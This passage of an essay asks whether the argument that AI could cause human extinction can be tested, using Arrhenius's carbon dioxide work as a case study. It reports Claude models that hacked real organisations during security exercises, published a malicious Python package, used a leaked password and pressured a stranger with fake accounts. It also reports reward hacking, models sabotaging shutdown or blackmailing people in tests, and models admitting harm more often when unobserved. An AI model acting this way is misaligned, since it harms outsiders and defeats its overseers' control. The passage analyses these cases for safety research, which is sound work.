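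### Arrhenius and the tube of gas

A cheap test can also mislead. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who was mainly interested in ice ages, calculated that halving the carbon dioxide in the air would cool Europe by 4 to 5°C, enough for an ice age, and that doubling it would warm the earth by 5 to 6°C. He thought doubling would take about three thousand years at the rate people were then burning coal.

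The physicist Knut Ångström answered Arrhenius in *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensäure* (1900) with an experiment by an assistant, J. Koch. Koch shone infrared radiation from a source at 100°C through a 30-centimetre tube of carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure. The gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation. When Koch reduced the pressure by a third, the amount absorbed changed by no more than 0.4% of the total. Ångström concluded that a little carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation it can, so adding more would hardly matter. He also objected that Arrhenius had relied on measurements that could not properly separate carbon dioxide from water vapour.

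Other scientists thought this settled the question. *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption* (1901), a notice in the American *Monthly Weather Review*, told geologists that Arrhenius's hypothesis "evidently fails".

Koch's experiment had two faults. The climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert recalculated it in *Part II: What Ångström didn't know* (2007) and found that the absorption should have changed by about 1%, so Koch had overestimated his accuracy. Koch had also compared amounts of gas that were too similar. The air above us then held about as much carbon dioxide as a 2.5-metre tube of the pure gas at sea level. Pierrehumbert thinks Koch would probably have found how absorption increases with the amount of gas if he had compared a 10-centimetre tube with a 1-metre one. A little carbon dioxide blocks almost all the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, but adding more keeps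 increasing absorption at the edges of that range.

The more serious fault was treating the atmosphere as one long tube. The earth loses much of its heat to space from high, thin layers of air. Adding carbon dioxide makes those layers less transparent, so radiation escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and emits less. The earth then absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends out, and warms until the two are equal again. This happens even if the air near the ground already absorbs all the radiation it can.

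A laboratory tube has no upper layers, so Koch would have got much the same reading whether or not carbon dioxide controls the climate. His result therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1. It looked decisive only because Ångström and his readers assumed that the atmosphere behaves like the gas in the tube.

Arrhenius (1901) replied at length in *Ueber die Wärmeabsorption durch Kohlensäure*. AIP says that he attacked Koch's measurement and argued that the dry upper layers were what mattered, but that other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about 4°C, but he was little known and published in a journal that few meteorologists read. Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, explained in 1938 that more carbon dioxide would raise the height at which the crucial absorption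 takes place. In 1951 a standard reference work on meteorology still said that scientists had abandoned the idea because water vapour already absorbs the same radiation.

Better instruments, many of them paid for by the American military, removed that objection by showing that the absorption bands are clusters of narrow lines, with gaps that let radiation through at low pressure. In 1952 Lewis Kaplan calculated that adding carbon dioxide must change the balance of radiation in the upper atmosphere. In 1956 Gilbert Plass used a computer to calculate the radiation in each layer of the atmosphere, and got a warming of 3 to 4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Later evidence points to about 3°C, so Arrhenius's figure was too high but his main idea was right.

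Arrhenius's claim about warming was rejected because of a mistaken published refutation, based on an experiment that one assistant did with a tube. Undoing the damage took more than half a century. Scientists largely ignored the people who pointed out the mistake, and few had a reason to hurry because hardly anyone thought that warming in the distant future was worth studying.

### Which cases people remember

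Famous refutations are a poor sample of startling claims. Suppose 1,000 startling claims have cheap tests and another 1,000 do not, and scientists ignore 950 in each group. Of the rest, they quickly refute the 50 with cheap tests and argue for years about the 50 without. A historian who collected quick refutations would find a cheap test every time, and might conclude that cheap tests keep claims from being ignored. In this example that conclusion would be wrong, because scientists ignore 95% of the claims in both groups.

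Ignored claims rarely leave much of a record. A professor who throws away a stranger's letter, for example, does not publish a paper about it. The ignored claims that people remember are often ones that turned out to be right, like Foote's and Hulburt's, because historians had a reason to look for them. This makes neglect seem more harmful than it usually is, since there may be hundreds of forgotten false claims for every one like Foote's.

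The cases in this section are also a selection. DAMA and string theory disprove the rule that scientists always ignore claims without a cheap test, but they cannot show how often scientists ignore such claims. Measuring that would require choosing the claims before their outcomes were known, for example by following up every startling claim that a physics department received by post in one year.

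A weaker version of the thesis fits the evidence better. Once many competent people care about a claim, a cheap decisive test usually ends the dispute among most of them within about a year. This happened with LK-99 and the four original cases. Without such a test, whether scientists keep studying a claim depends more on how much people would gain if it were true, who supports it, and whether the work is useful for anything else. DAMA's claim and string theory did well on these counts, and scientists kept studying them. Cold fusion would bring large gains if it were real, but later reports of it had few respected supporters, and most scientists did not read them.

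Scientists are therefore more likely to ignore a claim that has no cheap test, but they don't always do so. Foote's experiment shows that they can also ignore a claim that has one. We cannot tell whether scientists have ignored a claim, including the argument that AI could cause human extinction, just from how hard it is to test.

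## Which steps of the AI risk argument can be tested cheaply

The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction is a chain of claims, and some of them are much easier to test than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who were warning about AI long before chatbots became common, give a well-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most versions need something like these five steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold:

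| Step | Best available test | Cost | How decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses people at almost everything | Give people and AI systems the same tasks | Low for short tasks | Very, for today's systems; less so for forecasts |
| 2. Training gives AI goals its makers did not intend | Train copies of a model differently and compare them | Low for small models, high for leading ones | Moderately |
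| 3. AI hides those goals or pursues them against correction | Tempt models in simulations; study real incidents | Low to moderate | Weakly to moderately, since a model may recognise a test |
| 4. AI can prevail over people | Measure separate skills, such as hacking | Moderate, but a full trial could be the disaster itself | Weakly |
| 5. People do not stop it in time | See how people handled smaller incidents | Low | Weakly |

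If someone gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, the whole argument has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A test that raised the second step to 99% would raise the total only to 24%, while a test that lowered it to 7% would bring the total below 2%. Tests of the early steps can therefore weaken the argument far more than they can strengthen it.

### Measuring what AI can do

Anyone with access to an AI model can set it an exam or a programming task and mark the answer, so the first step is the cheapest to test. Long tasks, such as running a company for a year, cost more to test. It is harder to test whether AI will go on to surpass people at nearly everything. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own doubles every seven months, which means it grows about elevenfold in two years. The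 prediction that this trend will continue is risky in Popper's sense, because anyone can check it within months. Passing that check would not prove that the trend will last until AI has overtaken people at nearly everything.

### What training does to a model

Companies train AI models partly by rewarding them. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

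Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether this habit spreads to other behaviour. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. It then gave the variant and eight ordinary Claude models a simulated security exercise that they could complete only by breaking into an outside company's systems. None of the ordinary models attacked the company, but the variant did in 38% of runs.

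Ordinary Opus 4.8 was one of the eight, so the difference probably came from the extra training. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens by accident, because the researchers had set out to encourage reward hacking.

Anthropic also found that training can reduce bad behaviour. It trained a half-trained copy of another model, Claude Mythos 5, on extra exercises, many of which rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The researchers scored how much each version distorted the evidence to justify continuing, from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 6 for the half-trained copy, 2 for the version with the extra exercises and 4 for the version Anthropic released.

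Other researchers can try similar experiments on small models whose workings are public. Only the companies that make the leading models can retrain them, so outsiders need their cooperation, just as Blondlot's critics needed his to watch him at work.

### Claude models in real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations, and in September it added a fourth in a fuller assessment. In each case the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The model was told that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

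In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public library that supplies most software written in Python, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but usually carried on when researchers replayed that moment.

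In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to attack real systems because they took them for part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. By September the company had tested that explanation and no longer accepted it:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had said so about only 1%.
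- They replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on with harmful actions just as often, in about 45% of replays.
- They added a line stating outright that the connection was to the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
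- They reminded it which systems the exercise covered. It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had already taken three more turns.

The first two results are hard to explain as honest mistakes, but the third would be surprising if the models were completely indifferent to real harm. Together, the results suggest that the models continue a task unless something clearly forbids the next step. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

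The incidents therefore support a limited version of the second step. Training gave Mythos 5 a disregard for limits, which its makers did not want, but as far as anyone can tell it did not give the model an aim of its own. The incidents offer little support for the third step. The nearest thing to concealment was a small effect in the follow-up questions, where Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise.

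### The British simulations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, although AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to plant harmful code in a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it.

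*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed that run without internet access. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the stranger was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still went ahead with the attack every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in three of 25 replays.

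To find out whether this was a freak result, they wrote 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each one tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

| Model | Maker | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
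| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. The later models could have scored better because they were safer or because they were better at recognising tests, and it is hard to tell which from the improvement alone.

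The other results are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than concern about harm. GPT-6 Astra attacked at a high rate, which UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported, but in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fake. They were fake, so the attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had written much the same thing when its targets were real.

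Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

Simulations like these are fairly cheap. Both teams used versions of Petri, a public tool, so many researchers could run something similar. But AISI could also read the models' full chains of thought, which most outsiders cannot do.

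### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, warned a year before these incidents that research on AI "scheming" was repeating the old mistake of trying to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought that apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace did for ape language roughly what Wood had done for N-rays, but by examining his own project. He went through recordings of every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim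 repeatedly begged for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had operated the website because GPT-4 could not.

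Summerfield and colleagues also object that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. In one experiment, researchers gave a model maths problems, then asked it to shut down, and it sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but nobody would see that as a danger to humanity. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading about his affair in an email. The researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal, so the experiment showed that it could produce blackmail but gave little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

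Last, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". They argue that a language model can play many characters, and that an actor who plays a gangster need not be violent in real life.

These criticisms are strong against the studies they discuss but weaker against the 2026 work. Nobody designed the Claude incidents to tempt a model into misbehaving. Anthropic searched for every similar case instead of picking a vivid one, and both teams changed one thing at a time and counted the results. The reward-hacking experiment had a proper control. The comparison with actors is also much weaker when a model is connected to real machines, because a real company's database is just as exposed if the intruder is playing a part. It still matters for forecasting, because a model that was playing a hacker in a hacking exercise may behave quite differently as an office assistant.

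Some of the criticism still applies. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 showed "motivated reasoning" because it gave bad arguments that the stranger was simulated but no bad arguments that the stranger was real. Anthropic points out that many training tasks really are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, which would produce the same pattern. The copies that judged most of the evidence to be real count against this explanation, but they had not spent hours on an exercise that began by stating that there was no internet.

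### Why the last steps resist testing

A full test of the fourth and fifth steps would be to build an AI far more capable than people, with goals that nobody intended, and see whether it or humanity won. If the extinction claim were true, this test would kill everyone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test the claim directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires more powerful AI, which adds to any danger.

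Donahoe's warning about polywater had the same difficulty, but his critics could point out that the oceans had survived. No comparable natural experiment exists for AI.

Researchers therefore have to study weaker systems, which may be poor substitutes. S.K., a writer on an internet forum, argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so one with hostile goals would have nothing to gain by trying. Current models would then behave well whether or not stronger versions would turn against their makers, and their good behaviour would have a likelihood ratio near 1, like the reading from Koch's tube of carbon dioxide. Millions of friendly conversations would hardly help, because the models' weakness could explain all of them.

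This argument is sound, but only if a weak system can work out that it would lose and then consistently hide its goals. A system that acquired hostile goals before it acquired that skill would sometimes give itself away, so the absence of clumsy attempts is some evidence against such goals. Mythos 5 was not this cautious. It attacked strangers for the sake of an exercise and left a written record of its reasoning.

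The incidents also provide a little evidence about the last two steps. The library removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic thinks all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Ordinary defences limited the damage, although nobody running them knew an AI was responsible. But the fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

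Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in accepting limits and one without. The first did slightly better in tests of behaviour, but employees found the second much more useful, and the company released that one. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. This shows that people can weaken a precaution for ordinary commercial reasons, and can notice and correct the error when the consequences are small. It does not show what they would do if they could not recover from the first serious error.

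### What a useful model would have to contain

When an experiment is too dangerous, scientists can sometimes use a mathematical model instead. Kovarik and colleagues ask what such a model would have to include to examine the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this claim the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction.

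They explain their method with an example about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can settle this argument without being accurate in every detail, but the Moon in it has to move.

The argument for extinction that they examine has four parts. People cannot specify perfectly what they value. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to change its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Taken far enough, such changes would kill people, who depend on those surroundings. Finally, restrictions on the AI would fail if it were powerful enough. Each part implies a condition that any useful model has to meet, and Kovarik and colleagues add two general ones, the first and last in this table:

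| Condition | Something that fails it |
|---|---|
| Its designers tried to make it resemble the real situation | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| The things people care about are not basic building blocks | A game with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | An online conference venue made of fixed objects |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which only the boat can crash |
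| Restrictions on the AI can fail from within | A copy of the earth built in the game Minecraft |
| Experts can find nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best | The real world |

The last condition conflicts with the others. Experts can solve simple puzzles and some forms of poker, but those contain nothing like a society that an AI could dismantle. The real world meets the other conditions but is far too complicated to solve. Each condition seems to make a model more complex, so a model that meets the first five may be too complex for anyone to analyse. A model that fails only the last condition could still be useful for experiments, but it could not provide a proof. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not that risk is real.

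The "might" is needed because the paper does not prove that every suitable model is too complex. Arrhenius and his successors captured what mattered about carbon dioxide with a few layers of air, even though nobody can calculate the whole atmosphere exactly. Someone may find a similar simplification for AI. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers could split the question into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. Even a proof of their law would leave the practical question open, because the law concerns goals pursued without limit, and real systems may never come close to that.

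### The charge that the argument is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the harsher charge that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts nothing anyone can check. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They say a theory about how training shapes AI should also predict something about current systems, and they don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. Bad behaviour in current models would support the book's theory, but if the models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained them to seem friendly, so their behaviour reveals little about what they want.

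Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting that someone who brings homemade biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They complain that the theory fits good and bad behaviour equally well, and Popper made the same complaint about Adler.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution "trained" people to have children and got creatures that love ice cream, so AI companies will get equally unexpected results. Barnett and colleagues offer a rival theory. They argue that evolution can adjust only genes, which hold none of what a person learns in life, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so the resulting AI should match its training much more closely. They add that AI will probably pass through a long stage in which, like Microsoft today, it is hard to control but cannot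 defeat everyone, and that engineers can find and fix faults during that stage.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is partly right. The book's claim about what a superintelligence will want is far removed from anything researchers can measure today, and its defenders can explain away good behaviour too easily. But Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. If it does not, the absence of plots is no evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues therefore cannot fully maintain both that the theory is unfalsifiable and that the absence of plots counts against it.

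The charge also applies to only part of the argument. Barnett and colleagues themselves regard reward hacking as one of the more plausible future risks, because AI systems already do it. Reward hacking is an example of the second step, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it can lead to worse behavior.

### Three replies

An argument can be correct even if nobody can test it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared, made this point, writing that it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying that there is no empirical evidence. But logic can make us only as confident in a conclusion as we are in the premises, and the premises here are claims about how machines and people will behave. Where no evidence bears on them, the conclusion is uncertain, so calling extinction nearly certain, as the book's title does, is as unjustified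 as calling it nearly impossible.

Another reply is that the optimists have not tested their forecast either. S.K. argues that anyone who rejects the book's conclusion must believe either that vastly powerful AI is impossible or that methods that work on weak systems will keep working on strong ones. Nobody has shown either to be true. This is the best of the three replies, because the claim that engineers will keep fixing faults in time is also a prediction about systems that do not exist yet.

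The evidence for optimism is mixed. Barnett and colleagues note that language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In Anthropic's simulation of attempts to break out of a restricted computer system, the rate of misbehavior fell from 56% of runs for Opus 4.6 to none for Mythos 5.1. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, however, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. More capable models can do more harm when they misbehave, so the fixes have to improve faster than the models do.

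The two forecasts also don't need equal support to justify action. S.K. says a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, even if the other 80% were utopia. Price makes the same kind of argument about cold fusion. In both cases, we can't tell from the size of the stakes whether the chance is 20% or one in a million.

The third reply is that the theory did make predictions, and they came true. Barnett and colleagues quote six pieces of evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing someone in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at programming tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AI had strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail,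 cheating and antisemitism are typical of humans. Their objection is incomplete because, as another commenter on the forum observed, human goals in a superhuman system could be dangerous enough.

A better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares drew up the list after the events. But Kovarik and colleagues trace two relevant predictions to work published before modern chatbots. Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 that an AI might tamper with its own measure of success, and Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that one might satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its makers would hate. Reward hacking is a mild form of both, so Omohundro and Bostrom deserve some credit for predicting it.

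Reward hacking does little to show that AI will cause extinction, because people who expect AI faults to be ordinary and fixable also expect it. Testing the two views against each other would require each side to predict how the next few generations of models will behave. If training produces strange drives that engineers merely cover up, new tests should keep revealing serious misbehaviour in models that have passed all the old ones. If engineers are fixing the faults, models should increasingly pass new tests the first time, including tests they do not recognise as tests. Researchers could check these predictions within a few years, at no more risk than companies already take by building the models.

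## Whether AI risk arguments were ignored, and what missing rebuttals show

Tests of that kind need opponents who take each other seriously enough to commit to predictions, and for most of its history the AI risk argument had few such opponents. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom and others later developed this into a detailed argument about extinction, but few scholars outside their circle used or answered it. The editors of the magazine Asterisk recalled that when they began commissioning an issue on AI in January 2023, they expected their biggest task to be convincing anyone beyond "a small community of professional worriers".

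At least one serious answer had already appeared in 2016, when the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists his main objections. It is unclear how to measure intelligence, and growth that looks explosive on one scale can look steady on another. There is no obvious reason why rapid self-improvement should begin at the human level. Each improvement may also be harder than the last, or machines may reach a physical limit.

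In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues still found hardly any rigorous scholarly work against the argument. Critics had mostly made their points in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023 and so has an interest in making the critics look weak. But the team tried to state the critics' arguments better than the critics had. It is therefore fair to say that the argument was mostly ignored before 2023, but not that it was never answered.

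### *Nature* and the low bar

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers, and many scientists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called warnings about extinction "fearmongering narratives" and argued that they helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

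This objection concerns the effects of talking about the risk, so even if correct, it would not show that any step of the argument is false. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the objection itself. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry.

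Huw Price, who had written about the reputation trap in cold fusion, replied with Matthew Connolly in a preprint that July and in a letter that *Nature* printed in October. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) set out the principle behind their reply, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. Commercial aircraft have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species.

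By that standard, a critic must be at least 99.99999% sure that the AI risk argument is wrong before dismissing it. *Nature*'s editors could not have been that sure, especially when leading AI researchers disagreed with them. Price is not neutral, because he used to help run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, but that does not affect whether his point is right.

As with cold fusion, though, we cannot tell from high stakes whether a claim is true or which of many high-stakes claims to examine first. Donahoe's warning about polywater, for example, would have passed Price's test in 1969.

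### Which steps the critics attack

Since 2022 a few critics have written at greater length. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the exceptions to the general silence. The philosopher David Thorstad has written against the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that self-improving AI will quickly leave people far behind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025. Together with Walsh's article and two critiques from the previous section, these cover most of the argument:

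| Critic | Step under attack | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh; Thorstad | AI surpasses people at almost everything | Each improvement may be harder than the last |
| Müller and Cannon | AI has goals its makers did not intend | The argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses |
| Barnett and colleagues | AI has goals its makers did not intend | Training shapes AI much more directly than evolution shaped people |
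| Summerfield and colleagues | AI hides its goals | The experiments relied on anecdotes and lacked controls |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI prevails, and people do not stop it | AI will spread slowly, and people can keep control of it by ordinary means |

These critics give reasons for lowering the probability of one step or another in the argument, and readers have to judge by how much. None of them claims a result like Wood's with the prism.

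The objection about diminishing returns is the easiest to make precise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers AI that improves in generations, and proves that its ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The lengths of all the generations must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to infinity. In a simple model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, the generations get shorter and shorter. If each one doubles AI's ability and takes half as long as the one before, starting with two years, the total is:

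2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Suppose instead that each doubling requires twice as much research as the last. AI researchers then work twice as fast on a job that is twice as big, so every generation takes two years and there is no explosion. Walsh had this kind of obstacle in mind.

AI could still be dangerous if infinite growth were impossible. If every generation took at least a week, infinitely many generations would take infinitely long, so there would be no singularity in the mathematical sense. But after about four years, AI's ability would be doubling every week. The AI risk argument does not depend on an explosion, because AI could also surpass people through slow progress. Diminishing returns mainly help by giving people more time to find and fix faults.

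### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which it published in March 2024, describes how 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Eleven were worried experts suggested by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried expert for 31.

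| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically useful mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

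Many participants said even these small shifts had little to do with the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two groups' odds of catastrophe still differed by a factor of about 200. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of catastrophe would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to about 6%.

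The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics otherwise cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried experts cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend. AI's effects on the economy in the next few years would hardly have changed either side's views.

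The forecasts in the table show that both groups expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, so they agreed on the step that is easiest to test. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI would develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones. The worried experts also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

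One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the result counted heavily against people worried about AI, since their best arguments had failed to persuade forecasters chosen for their accuracy. This objection is weaker because the superforecasters had not predicted AI as well as they predict politics. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a September 2025 check on an earlier contest by the same institute, in which superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI achievements that had since happened. The experts had underestimated progress too. Neither error is much evidence about whether powerful AI would be hostile, since nobody has had a chance to make and check predictions about that.

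Stubbornness of this kind is common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on a shared study said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. That pressure kept researchers going because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

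The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days.

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and the European Commission asked for global rules. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton among the speakers. On 23 September, lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders's office, lists penalties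 of up to 20 years in prison.

President Donald Trump was not persuaded, and when reporters asked whether he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was more worried about losing the AI race to China. He next said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns (CNA, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*), and on 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology.

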